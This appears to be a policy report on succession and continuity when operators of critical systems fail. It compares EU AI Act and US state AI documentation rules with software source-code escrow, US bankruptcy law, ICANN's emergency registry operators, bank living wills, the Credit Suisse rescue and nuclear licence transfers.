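The EU's AI Act has separate documentation rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as the large models behind chatbots. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems by a year or more.

| | High-risk systems (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | General-purpose models (Article 53, Annex XI) |
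|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the design | Key design choices, with rationale and assumptions | Key design choices, with rationale and assumptions |
| Development | Methods, architecture, data, computing resources, signed test reports | Architecture, training methods, data, computing resources, energy use |
| Updating | Required, with a description of changes over the system's life | Required |
| How long to keep it | 10 years after the system goes on the market | No period in Article 53 |
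| If the provider goes bankrupt | Each member state must set conditions that keep the documents available to its authorities | No provision |
| Start date | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

Annex XI also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to describe how they evaluated their models, tested them against attack and fine-tuned them. Developers of free and open-source models outside this class are exempt from Annex XI.

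These rules do well on the first criterion because both annexes require the reasons behind a design, which many older regimes do not. But neither annex specifies how much detail to give. A developer could explain its choice of training method in two sentences or in 200 pages, and a regulator with no plans to retrain the model might accept the shorter version.

It is harder to judge whether the documents will match the system. The provider must keep them up to date, but the Act, unlike the NRC, does not require regular filings signed by an officer. A provider of a general-purpose model must give its documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, and if neither asks, nobody outside the company will know whether it is accurate. Developers also change their models and the software around them far more often than an operator rebuilds part of a reactor, so the documents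 can go out of date sooner.

The rules are weakest on the third criterion. Article 18 is one of the few provisions in any AI law that covers what happens when a provider fails. It requires each member state to decide in advance how its authorities will keep access to the documents if a provider, or a provider's EU representative, established there goes bankrupt or closes before the 10 years are up. A government could require a copy beforehand, or it could have its officials ask the insolvency administrator for any documents still on the company's servers.

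Article 18 also keeps the documents available only to the authorities. The Act requires them to protect trade secrets and source code, so they could not simply pass the file on to a company that wanted to take over the system, much as the FAA could not give Herrick his plans. The provision does not apply when a provider is still in business but has lost the right to run the system, and it covers only high-risk systems. A bankrupt developer of a leading general-purpose model would fall outside it, unless the company was also the provider of a high-risk system. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to keep the documentation of their general-purpose models for 10 years, but a bankrupt company may be unable to do so.

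### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the models requiring the most computing power. It places the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. They must also report serious safety incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. If a developer removes sensitive details from a published document, it must keep the full version for five years.

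A successor could learn from these papers which dangers the developer had looked for and which incidents it had had. That would be useful, much as a plant's history of faults is useful to a new reactor operator. But the papers would not explain how to run the model, and the full versions remain with the developer. The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from unauthorised transfer. This is a sensible precaution against theft, but the law has no matching provision for an authorised transfer.

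New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar because the governor signed it on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more useful to a successor. It would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. A new operator could have rerun the tests to check whether its copy of the model still behaved the same way.

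Illinois House Bill 3506, introduced in 2025, would have required developers to publish safety protocols and undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor would at least have had to compare the protocol with what the company did, which nobody did at Millstone for years. Like the other two states' measures, the bill addressed whether a developer managed its risks but did not provide for anyone else to take over.

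### Whether anyone else could run the system

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that AI developers should document their safety work much more fully, and they draw on nuclear power and aviation to explain how. They propose, among other things, that developers record each decision to accept a risk for some benefit, and why they made it. These records would be very useful to a successor. They also argue that good documentation protects responsible developers from liability, which gives companies a reason to produce it.

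The same incentive could make the documents less useful to a successor. A company that expects a court to read its file will want to show that it considered every risk and acted reasonably. A successor would rather know which test the engineers did not fully trust, or which component they were afraid to touch. Lawyers tend to advise against writing these doubts down. Kierans and colleagues identify a related danger in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, where formal compliance procedures allowed people to overlook safety problems they did not want to know about.

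A stranger could not run a nuclear plant from compliance documents alone. They would also need the operating procedures and people who had used them. With those in place, an accurate safety report would save years of work. An aircraft is an easier case, because a qualified mechanic who has never met the manufacturer can maintain one from the instructions. Building a new one is harder, and Viking had decades of experience with other de Havilland aircraft before it tried to do so.

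An AI developer's documents would be less useful than either. A reactor operator's successor at least has the reactor, but neither Annex IV nor Annex XI requires an AI provider to file the model weights, training data or code with anyone. Regulators can ask for access to source code in some circumstances, but only to check the provider's compliance. A company could therefore meet its documentation duties in full and leave its successor with an accurate description of the model but no copy of it.

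If the successor did have the weights, the documents would be more useful, but it would still have trouble judging whether a change was safe. Kierans and colleagues cite aviation's software standard, DO-178C, as a good example because it requires developers to keep traceable documents throughout the software's life. An engineer can follow a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it and the tests that check them. Nobody can yet do this reliably for the billions of numbers in a large model. Its developers can record why they chose a training method, but they often cannot explain why the finished model behaves as it does, so a law could not make them document the reasons.

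## Source-code escrow

Companies that buy business software may not have the source code they would need to maintain it themselves. Since the 1980s, many have signed contracts that require the supplier to deposit the code with a neutral escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier can no longer support the product. But the deposit may be incomplete or out of date by the time the customer needs it. American bankruptcy law also once let a failed supplier cancel its customer's right to use the software.

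### Why the running program is not enough

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that people can read and change. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Suppliers usually give customers only the object code. In *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers Under 11 U.S.C. §365*, Raymond compares these suppliers to a restaurant that serves a dish and keeps the recipe secret.

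A customer can keep running object code after its supplier closes, but cannot easily repair it, because the compiler discards most of the names and comments that show what each part is for. The customer needs the source code to fix a security flaw or to correct a payroll program after a change in tax law. Suppliers have good reason to withhold the source code, because secrecy makes the design harder to copy and protects their income from maintenance and upgrades. Raymond notes that secrecy is also cheaper than suing people who copy.

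### What goes into the deposit

The supplier, the customer and the agent usually sign one agreement. Sometimes the supplier signs with the agent alone and gives it a list of customers who may claim the code. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises customers to read any such agreement, because it may define the grounds for release differently from their own contract. The customer normally pays the agent's fees. If the supplier pays them instead, it might stop when it is close to bankruptcy, and the agent could then refuse to release the code.

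A customer needs more than the source code to rebuild a program:

| Item | Purpose | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The text that programmers change | The customer can run the program but not repair it |
| Build scripts | Instructions for turning the code into a working program | Programmers must work out the steps by trial and error |
| Dependencies | Other people's components and tools, in the right versions | The code may not compile, or may behave differently |
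| Documentation | How the program works and why | Programmers can rebuild it but may not know what is safe to change |
| Credentials | Passwords and cryptographic keys | The rebuilt program may be unable to reach its data or install updates |

A supplier often has the right to use another company's component but not to pass that right on to its customers. In an excerpt from her 2018 guide in Contreras's *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (2022), the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker points out that customers rarely consider this. Open-source components avoid the problem because anyone may use them. Meeker recommends depositing copies of them anyway, to preserve the exact versions the program needs.

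The agreement usually requires the supplier to make a new deposit whenever it sends the customer a new version, but according to Meeker, suppliers often fail to do so. If a customer runs version 9 and the agent holds the code for version 7, the customer can rebuild only version 7.

### Checking that it works

The basic check of an escrow deposit reveals very little. Iron Mountain, which was long a leading escrow agent, describes its standard inspection in its *Escrow verification services FAQ*. If the paperwork lists three CDs labelled A, B and C, staff count the CDs and read the labels. Customers who want to know what is on the CDs must pay for one of four levels of verification.

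| Level | What the agent does | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory and analysis | Lists the contents, looks for build instructions and identifies the tools needed | Whether the code compiles |
| 2. Compile test | Recreates the supplier's programming environment from the deposit and compiles the code | Whether the result matches the customer's version |
| 3. Binary comparison | Compares the rebuilt files with the program the customer runs | Whether the rebuilt program works when installed |
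| 4. Full usability test | Installs the rebuilt program and tests it | Whether the customer's own programmers could maintain it |

Iron Mountain recommends verifying the deposit when the escrow begins and again after any material change to the software. Verification is best done while the supplier is still in business and can provide whatever is missing. The agent runs the test away from the supplier's offices, as the customer would have to if the supplier failed. But the supplier first fills in a questionnaire about the software and may answer questions during the test, which it could not do after going out of business.

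Storing the code is fairly cheap. Basic escrow with Escode starts at about £1,600 a year, according to Codekeeper, a rival agent. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* offers an analysis of a deposit for $1,095. The price of a full rebuild depends on the software, so Iron Mountain, whose escrow business Escode now owns, quoted for each job separately.

### Getting the code released

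The two sides negotiate hardest over the release conditions. Suppliers seldom object to releasing the code if they go out of business. They are more reluctant to release it if they enter bankruptcy to reorganise, because they may continue to support the product. They also resist releasing it if they break their maintenance obligations, especially if those obligations are vague. Release on a change of ownership is harder still to negotiate, because it could deter potential buyers of the company.

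When a customer claims that one of these events has occurred, the agent usually tells the supplier and gives it a fixed period to object. If the supplier sends "contrary instructions", the agent keeps the code until the dispute is resolved. Agents want to avoid liability, and Contreras writes that any objection will usually block release until a court orders it. Customers therefore often ask for fast arbitration, because the code is little help if it arrives a year after the fault they needed it to fix.

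Release on demand is a less common arrangement in which the agent hands over the code as soon as the customer claims it, and a supplier that disagrees has to contest the release afterwards. This would suit a successor that expected to remove an unwilling incumbent, because under the usual terms a supplier that is still in business can easily object and keep the code from the customer until the dispute ends. Few suppliers are likely to agree to release on demand, since a customer could obtain their most valuable secret with a false claim.

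The customer also needs a licence to change the code. Meeker advises customers to have the supplier grant this licence at the outset, on condition that they use it only after the escrow agent releases the code. If the supplier only promises to grant a licence later, the customer may need a court to enforce the promise, and courts are reluctant to do so. Her sample clause, which favours the supplier, lets the customer maintain the program and correct errors but not develop it into a new product. The licence normally lasts as long as the customer's original right to use the software.

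### Lubrizol and section 365(n)

In the early 1980s Richmond Metal Finishers licensed its metal-coating process to Lubrizol. Richmond filed for bankruptcy a year later and wanted to cancel the licence so it could sell or license the technology on better terms. US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company reject an "executory" contract, one in which both sides still have important duties to perform. Richmond's remaining duties included warning Lubrizol of patent lawsuits and defending them, while Lubrizol had to account for its use of the process and pay royalties.

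In 1985 a federal appeals court ruled that the contract was executory and that Richmond could reject it. Lubrizol lost the right to use the process and could only claim damages from a bankrupt company. The judges acknowledged that their decision could have a "chilling effect" on companies' willingness to deal with firms in financial difficulty, but said the law required it. Most software licences also impose continuing duties on both sides, so a customer with a perfect escrow deposit could still have lost the right to run the program.

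Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Intellectual Property Bankruptcy Protection Act* (1988) argued that Congress had never meant to let bankrupt licensors take such rights from their customers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.Rep. No. 100-1012* (1988) argued that the courts had applied the existing law properly and that the technology industry was asking for special protection.

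Under section 365(n), if a bankrupt supplier rejects a licence, the customer can either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep the rights it had immediately before the bankruptcy for the rest of the contract. Westermeier (2010), in *Strategies Relating to the U.S. Bankruptcy Laws and Information Technology*, warns that such damages claims generally yield very little. A customer that keeps its rights must continue to pay royalties and cannot deduct its losses from them. The supplier no longer has to maintain or improve the software, so the customer may urgently need the source code.

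Customers who keep their rights after a bankrupt licensor rejects the contract can end up paying more than they expected. In a case decided by an appeals court in 1994, the licensee of a machine that sold French fries stopped paying its licence fee of $50,000 a month six months after the licensor filed for bankruptcy, claiming that the machine had a design defect. The licensor then rejected the contract, and the licensee chose to keep its rights. The licensee argued that the fee was not a "royalty", but the court disagreed, and it had to pay $350,000 in arrears and another $400,000 in instalments. Morgan Lewis advises software customers to have maintenance charges listed separately from licence fees, so that they can stop paying for support they no longer receive. Westermeier suggests agreeing in advance on a royalty of 10% to 20% of the old maintenance fee.

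Section 365(n) also protects the customer's rights under "any agreement supplementary to" the licence. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that this wording was meant to cover escrow, which the parties usually arrange in a separate document with a third party. The customer keeps its rights under the escrow agreement even if the bankrupt supplier rejects that too. Escrow agreements therefore now commonly declare that they are supplementary to the licence, which makes it harder to argue later that they are independent contracts outside the section's protection. Eric Goldman's *Drafting Exercises* includes a sample clause with this declaration.

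Under this protection, the customer can demand only material that existed on the day of the bankruptcy filing and that the contract already entitled it to receive. As Westermeier writes, "you cannot retain rights you never had". If the deposit is incomplete, nobody has to write the missing build instructions.

The new section also changed what customers want from a contract. Under *Lubrizol*, a customer was safer if its licence was not executory. But section 365(n) applies only to executory contracts, so *Bankruptcy of supplier*, part of a purchasing manual from Virginia's state IT agency (VITA), advises public buyers to include enough continuing duties on both sides to ensure the licence counts as executory.

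In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the reasoning behind *Lubrizol* in a case about trademarks, which section 365(n) does not cover. It held that a bankrupt licensor that rejects a contract breaks it but does not take back the licence. Customers still need section 365(n) for access to the source code, because it requires the bankrupt supplier to hand over what the contract promised and to let the customer get it from the escrow agent.

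### When bankruptcy itself is the trigger

Many escrow agreements release the code as soon as the supplier files for bankruptcy, but it is unclear whether American courts would enforce this. Section 365(e)(1) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code bars changes to rights under an executory contract after the filing if they are based solely on a clause about the company's bankruptcy, insolvency or financial condition, known as an ipso facto clause. The supplier could argue that the customer gained its right to the code only because of such a clause. The customer could reply that Congress wrote section 365(n) partly to protect escrow.

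Raymond, who once worked for an escrow company, could find no court decision in 2007 on whether clauses requiring delivery of the code on the supplier's bankruptcy were enforceable. He thought Congress's intentions favoured the customer if the supplier had rejected the licence. The customer's case is weaker if the supplier keeps the contract and is still maintaining the software. Westermeier was more confident, and wrote in 2010 that such clauses were enforceable.

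A customer can avoid most of the doubt by having the agreement release the code if the supplier stops supporting the product, closes down or rejects the licence, since section 365(e)(1) mentions none of these triggers. If the supplier delays deciding whether to reject the licence, the customer can demand in writing that it either perform the contract or hand over whatever code the contract provides for.

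The customer may still need the bankruptcy court's permission. A bankruptcy filing automatically stops others from taking or controlling the company's property. In 1987 an appeals court ruled that Codex, a buyer of computer equipment, had broken this rule by cancelling a contract with a bankrupt supplier. It held that even a buyer with a valid reason to cancel must first ask the bankruptcy court. Codex had to pay punitive damages.

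A customer that already has the software is in a stronger position. The Department of Justice continued to use case-tracking software after its supplier, Inslaw, filed for bankruptcy, and installed it in 23 more offices. Inslaw claimed that the department was exercising control over the company's property, but an appeals court disagreed in 1991 and left other courts to decide whether the department had broken the contract. A customer that persuades its supplier to hand over the source code at the start would therefore avoid several of these legal problems and would not need an escrow agent.

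### An illustrative failure

Suppose a factory plans its maintenance with a program from a small supplier, which closes on 1 June 2026. That same week, somebody finds a security flaw in the program, and the factory has to take it offline until it can fix the flaw. Planning by hand costs an extra $15,000 a week. When the escrow agent releases the code, the factory hires three programmers for a total of $18,000 a week. These figures are invented.

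In the first case, the supplier made its last deposit in April 2025, 14 months earlier, and nobody tested it. It lacks the build instructions and two commercial components. In the second case, the supplier made a deposit in May 2026, after its final update, and the agent rebuilt the program from it.

| | Old, untested deposit | Recent, tested deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for release | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
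| Identify and obtain missing components | 3 weeks | None |
| Rebuild the program | 5 weeks | 1 week |
| Recreate changes made since the deposit | 5 weeks | None |
| Fix the flaw and test the program | 1 week | 1 week |
| **Total time** | **16 weeks** | **4 weeks** |
| Programmers | $252,000 | $36,000 |
| Planning by hand | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$492,000** | **$96,000** |

The tested deposit saves $396,000. A rebuild test that costs $20,000 a year is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a failure is above about 5% a year. For a stable supplier the chance may be much lower, and the factory might reasonably test less often. An inventory at about EscrowTech's price is much easier to justify. It would probably have revealed the missing instructions and components, and since each week of delay costs $33,000, saving a single day would have covered its price.

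The calculation would be different for an operator that could not work by hand. If the program controlled a safety system, 16 weeks without it might mean 16 weeks without production, and even a small chance of failure could justify frequent tests.

### How often deposits are complete

The best-known figures come from Iron Mountain, a company that sold verification. Its 2009 press release, *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification*, reports that 66% of escrow deposits were incomplete and that 92% required additional input from programmers. The release attributes both percentages to Iron Mountain's own statistics, not to the survey in its title. The survey results it reports, from 174 IT and business leaders, concern attitudes and habits, such as the 62% of companies that always or sometimes included escrow in their software agreements.

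Other versions followed. The company's undated FAQ said that over 76% of deposits were incomplete, repeated the 92% figure, and added that 38% of verified deposits had no configuration or build instructions. Iron Mountain's *Product Profile* in a supplier directory raised the share of incomplete deposits to 80–90%, citing unnamed "studies".

None of these documents gives the number of deposits tested or how much had to be missing for a deposit to count as incomplete. The 76% covers only deposits that customers sent in for analysis. Those customers may have had doubts about their suppliers, in which case the figure would overstate the problem, but suppliers that expected a test may have prepared their deposits more carefully. The 92% could include anything from a question about a password to a request for half the code.

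If the two percentages from 2009 describe the same deposits, at least 26% of them were complete but still required help from the supplier's programmers, so the files alone would not have been enough, as in nuclear plants. Meeker's experience as a lawyer supports this general finding, though not the percentages. She writes that deposits are often out of date, their code is often poorly documented, and customers often lack the staff to fix it.

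There seem to be no published figures on how often escrow agents release deposits, though escrow companies offer anecdotes. In Iron Mountain's *The case for technology escrow*, an executive describes a publishing company whose software developer ran out of money and closed. The publisher earned a good share of its income from the software, and it obtained the source code so that it could maintain and keep selling the product. The case shows that a release can be valuable, but not how likely a customer is to need one.

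### What Virginia tells its agencies

Public buyers have more bargaining power than most customers, and some use it to ask for escrow. VITA's *Source code escrow*, another section of Virginia's manual, tells state agencies to expect resistance from suppliers and to insist on clearly defined release conditions. It says the supplier should keep the deposit up to date and the agency should be able to check it. It also calls it "advisable" to require verification, and its suggested steps range from cataloguing the files to compiling and testing the program. These are recommendations, and the manual does not make escrow compulsory for every purchase.

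The manual is less careful about bankruptcy. One of its suggested release conditions is any event that endangers the supplier's financial stability. An agency could use this condition before the supplier files for bankruptcy, but afterwards the supplier could challenge it as an ipso facto clause. The manual suggests safer triggers, such as the supplier closing or failing to support the software, but they are in a separate section on bankruptcy, so an agency that read only the section on escrow could miss them.

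### Hosted software

Meeker writes that escrow used to be an expected part of a software licence but is now much rarer, because customers can more easily find substitutes for a failed supplier's product and many engineers doubt that escrow works. Another reason is that many suppliers now run the software on their own or rented computers, and customers use it over the internet.

A customer whose supplier fails can keep using installed software and may have months to find a replacement, but can lose hosted software and its own data as soon as the supplier stops paying for the computers. Having the source code does not solve this, because the customer would first have to recreate the databases, servers and outside services that the program uses. Meeker considers it "nearly impossible" to capture all this properly in an escrow deposit.

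Agents have tried to adapt. Iron Mountain advises customers to add a description of the operating environment to the deposit and to arrange separate access to their data. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* includes a list of the cloud accounts and servers the supplier uses. Someone else with working credentials for those accounts could keep the service running while the customer looks for a replacement. But the supplier can change a password at any time, so the agent would have to test the credentials regularly. Somebody would also have to pay the cloud provider's bills.

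A deposit of an AI model's weights would have the same weakness if the successor had no suitable computers to run them on. Domain-name registries also deposit their data with escrow agents, but they can have a standby operator ready to run the service as well. The successor to a hosted system needs a similar arrangement, because an organisation that has never run the system can do little at first with even a perfect copy of the code.

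## Handovers that are planned and rehearsed in advance

The authorities that oversee domain names, large banks and nuclear plants all prepare for an operator's replacement while the operator is still in place. The domain-name authority keeps standby operators under contract, and they have taken over seven domains since 2017, all tiny. Bank regulators make banks write plans for their own failure, though Switzerland did not use the plan it had ready for Credit Suisse in 2023. Nuclear regulators assess a new operator before the old one leaves.

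### RegisterFly

Anyone who buys a domain name depends on two companies. The registrar sells the name and keeps the customer's details. The registry runs the top-level domain, such as .org, and keeps its master list of names. Both have contracts with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that coordinates the system.

RegisterFly was a domain name registrar that collapsed in 2006 and early 2007, amid customer complaints and an internal lawsuit. ICANN met its executives twice in 2006 without result. ICANN (2007) reported that it then sent two employees to copy the company's registration data, but RegisterFly refused to let them in. On 21 February 2007, ICANN gave the company 15 working days to remedy its breaches. RegisterFly handed over part of the data on 5 March. At the end of March, ICANN sued for the rest and asked the court to order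 an update every 48 hours, according to ICANNWiki, an online encyclopedia about ICANN.

ICANN could cancel RegisterFly's accreditation if it did not remedy its breaches in time, but that would not have rescued the customers. To move a name to another registrar, a customer needs a code, and nobody could safely give out the codes without knowing who owned which name. RegisterFly's contract required it to deposit this information in escrow, but ICANN had never enforced the requirement, as CircleID, an internet industry website, pointed out at the time. Levine (2007), in *Registerfly Victims Really Stuck*, warned that there might be no other record of the names' real owners. In May 2007 another registrar, GoDaddy, agreed to take over the names.

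The failure prompted an ICANN workshop on registrar escrow. It also made people ask what would happen if a registry failed, which would affect every name in a domain at once. Neylon (2007) reported in *ICANN Getting Worried About Registries and Registrars?* that the registry for .travel had recently had a "close call".

### Standby registries

ICANN now requires every new registry to deposit its data in escrow. ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026), the standard contract, requires a registry to comply with the escrow rules within 14 days of its domain going live. ICANN can audit the registry's compliance with the contract twice a year.

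ICANN also monitors five functions that must continue whatever happens to the company, which ICANN (2017) lists:

- answering computers that ask for the internet address behind a name
- running the system through which registrars add and change names
- running the directory of who holds each name, long known as Whois
- making the escrow deposits
- maintaining DNSSEC, the digital signatures that let a computer check that an answer is genuine

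Each function has an emergency threshold. For the directory it is 24 hours of downtime in a week, according to Domain Incite, a news site about the domain-name business. If a registry crosses a threshold, ICANN may appoint an emergency operator. It may also do so at the registry's request, or when it moves a domain to a new operator after a contract ends. ICANN alone decides, and it does not always act. The directory for .gdn, a domain run by a Russian company, crossed the threshold in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022, and ICANN left the company in charge each time.

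The registry must give the emergency operator all the data it needs, including the escrowed data. ICANN can also direct requests to the new operator's servers without the old registry's help, by changing the domain's entry in the root zone, the directory at the top of the domain name system.

Nominet, which runs .uk, and its Chinese and Canadian equivalents, CNNIC and CIRA, are on standby. They already perform the same five functions every day for millions of names. ICANN's *Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Agreement* (2013) provides for a readiness exercise and then a yearly inspection. ICANN will not assign an emergency to an operator until that operator has passed an inspection of its readiness for transfers. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand*, ICANN has also rehearsed a transfer on .doosan, a real domain that a Korean conglomerate had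 abandoned. The rehearsal was easy because the domain had only ever had one working address.

ICANN used to require each registry to provide a bond, called the Continued Operations Instrument, to pay for the emergency operator. In 2023 its board refused to exempt companies that run a domain only for their own brand, because ICANN would have had no fund to draw on if one of them failed. Yet the 2026 contract drops the bond for every registry that signs it. A registry must still repay the emergency costs to get its domain back, but a bankrupt registry will not try to do so. Unless ICANN sets money aside in some other way, it will have to pay for such rescues itself.

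### Seven small emergencies

| Domain | Taken over | Reason | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| .wed | December 2017 | Contract with technical provider expired; directory offline | 39 |
| .desi | October 2023 | Registry gave up and asked for a transfer | Nearly 1,900 |
| .nowruz | July 2024 | Technical provider withdrew; directory offline | About a dozen |
| .pars, .shia, .tci and a Persian-script domain | July 2024 | Same registry and provider as .nowruz | None |

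Atgron, a small American company, ran the .wed registry and sold names to engaged couples for about $50 a year. After two years it charged $30,000 to renew, so that couples would give up their names and others could use them. Only one registrar agreed to sell the names. In late 2017, when Atgron's contract with its technical provider was about to expire, it turned off its directory for a week. Domain Incite's explanation is that Atgron hoped to trigger the emergency programme so that a successor would take over and keep its customers' names working. *As .wed goes EBERO, did the first new gTLD just fail?* (Murphy, 2017) had earlier described the handover to Nominet in this first emergency as "controlled".

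Atgron took ICANN through mediation and arbitration to keep its contract, and lost it only in October 2020, almost three years after Nominet had taken over the operation. The 39 domain names worked throughout. The programme could protect customers during the dispute because ICANN moved the operation before arguing about the contract. With software escrow, the customer usually has to wait for the code while the supplier objects.

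The programme has been much worse at finding permanent successors. ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021) announced a competition, to finish by the end of that year. The highest bidder would have to pass financial and technical checks, and Atgron would receive the proceeds, minus ICANN's costs and any unpaid fees. But IANA's *Delegation Record for .WED* still showed the domain in the emergency programme when it was last updated in January 2025. Emergency operation is also very limited. According to OpenSRS's *DESI transitioned to Nominet EBERO*, existing .desi names continued to work after the transfer, but nobody could register new ones. Without new customers, a domain becomes harder to sell the longer it stays in the programme.

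The .desi transfer also revealed a technical problem. The root zone contains a fingerprint of the key each registry uses to sign its data. If a new operator signs with a different key while the old fingerprint is still there, computers that check signatures will reject its answers. ICANN therefore removed the fingerprint for .desi during the transfer, as Arias (2023) told technical staff at other organisations in *DESI to Be Placed in the Emergency Back-end Registry Operator Program*. The names still worked, but they temporarily lost their protection against forged answers. The transfer of .nowruz the next year was the first to keep the signatures intact. Nominet credited this to close cooperation with ICANN and the outgoing technical provider, so a hostile provider could probably have caused the same loss of protection again.

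The seven domains had fewer than 2,000 names in total. Nobody has yet had to use the programme for a domain with millions of names, or against a registry determined to keep running its domain.

### Living wills

The Dodd-Frank Act requires large banks in the United States to write resolution plans, commonly called living wills, that set out a strategy for the bank's orderly resolution under bankruptcy if it fails or is in serious financial distress (Federal Reserve, 2025). Most of the largest banks plan to put only the parent company into bankruptcy. Its shareholders and bondholders would bear the losses. The subsidiaries that hold deposits and make payments would stay open, so the successor would be largely the same organisation with different owners.

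This works only if the subsidiaries can function without the parent. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, parts of the group lost access to computer systems and staff that belonged to other parts. In 2019, the regulators therefore issued guidance asking each of the eight largest US banks to identify the services its critical operations share and to map which operations depend on which services. Each bank should also have contracts that suppliers cannot cancel just because it has entered resolution, and a plan to retain key staff. This resembles the IAEA's competence map but includes suppliers and legal entities as well as people.

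The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* explains that the regulators classify weaknesses as deficiencies, which could make a plan unworkable, or shortcomings, which are less serious. If a bank does not correct a deficiency, they can jointly require more capital or restrict its growth, and after two more years they can make it sell parts of the business.

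In April 2016 the regulators jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The banks had until October to correct the deficiencies, and four did so. Wells Fargo had still not dealt properly with its shared services or simplified its corporate structure, so in December the regulators barred it from setting up foreign banking subsidiaries or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the restrictions the following April, after it had revised its plan again. The power to stop a bank from expanding gives regulators a way to make it take the mapping seriously long before it is needed.

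In the latest round, regulators found no deficiencies or shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced in May. They were also satisfied that four of the US banks had fixed earlier weaknesses in their plans for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. Jonathan Gould, a member of the FDIC's board, had objections and abstained from the vote to release the feedback, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026). The plans have clearly improved since 2016, but none of the eight banks has had to carry one out, so regulators can still judge only how well the banks have prepared.

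### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was the first bank of global importance to come close to needing its crisis plan. Swiss rules require three such plans. In the recovery plan, a bank explains how it would stabilise itself, and in the emergency plan, how it would keep payments and other essential services in Switzerland running. The regulator, FINMA, writes the resolution plan for restructuring the whole group. *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (Al Arabiya English, 2023) reported that Credit Suisse had received full marks for its resolution planning only months before it needed rescuing.

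FINMA (2023) attributed the collapse of Credit Suisse to management errors, repeated scandals and a poorly implemented strategy, which made clients lose confidence in the bank. Clients withdrew so much money that by mid-March 2023 the bank was at risk of immediate insolvency, despite an emergency loan from the central bank. Over one weekend the government used emergency powers to push through a takeover by UBS, the country's other global bank. UBS paid 3 billion francs, and the state promised to cover as much as 9 billion francs of its losses. FINMA also wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds.

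The authorities maintain that the resolution plan would have worked but that the merger was safer. FINMA (2024) described resolution as prepared and viable, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. FINMA's chief executive at the time, Urban Angehrn, said that planning had given the authorities options that "simply did not exist ten years ago", according to Swissinfo. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued soon after the takeover that it was the wrong moment to experiment with winding up a global bank.

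Critics argue that a plan has little value if the authorities dare not use it in a crisis. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, which reported on the crisis to the Swiss finance ministry, wrote that the takeover had raised questions about whether the country's rules for such banks were viable. The Financial Stability Board itself found obstacles, including uncertainty over how US securities law would apply to bonds held by US investors. A later parliamentary inquiry blamed the bank's managers but thought the authorities should have recognised the danger sooner. *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle?* (Wenger, 2025) reports that the inquiry also accepted that the merger had helped to prevent a global crisis.

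The two accounts disagree less than they appear to. The plan may well have been legally and technically ready, but nobody had ever used such a plan on a bank this large, and the authorities had a weekend to choose between it and a buyer that already ran the same kind of business in the same country. The plan was also designed mainly to deal with losses. Loyens & Loeff's *Credit Suisse crisis FINMA report on lessons learned* notes that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements, but that this did not stop the loss of confidence. A stronger bank's name persuaded clients to stay, which new owners and fresh capital might not have done.

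The merger left no other Swiss bank large enough to take over UBS, so the plans for UBS matter more than those for Credit Suisse did. FINMA suspended its reviews of UBS's recovery plan for two years while the bank absorbed Credit Suisse, then approved a new version submitted in 2025. FINMA (2025) believed that it could resolve UBS by making bondholders bear the losses. It also found that UBS's emergency plan largely met the legal requirements but could not yet "be regarded as executable".

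### Nuclear licences

A nuclear regulator usually plans a handover with a specific successor that wants to take over the plant. In Britain, the successor applies for a new licence and may have to rehearse through shadow working. In the United States, it can take over the existing licence, but only with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent.

Before approving a licence transfer, the NRC checks whether the new holder would qualify for the licence in its own right. When Vistra, which operated the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, bought Energy Harbor, it needed the NRC's consent for four reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves transfer of licences* reports that the NRC found Vistra technically and financially qualified, with the required decommissioning funds and no foreign ownership or control. Technical competence depends on the organisation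 and its staff. To show it is financially qualified, a company that does not sell power at regulated prices must estimate its operating costs for the first five years and identify where the money will come from. Vistra had been running reactors for over 30 years, and because it was buying the whole company, it also took on staff who knew the plants.

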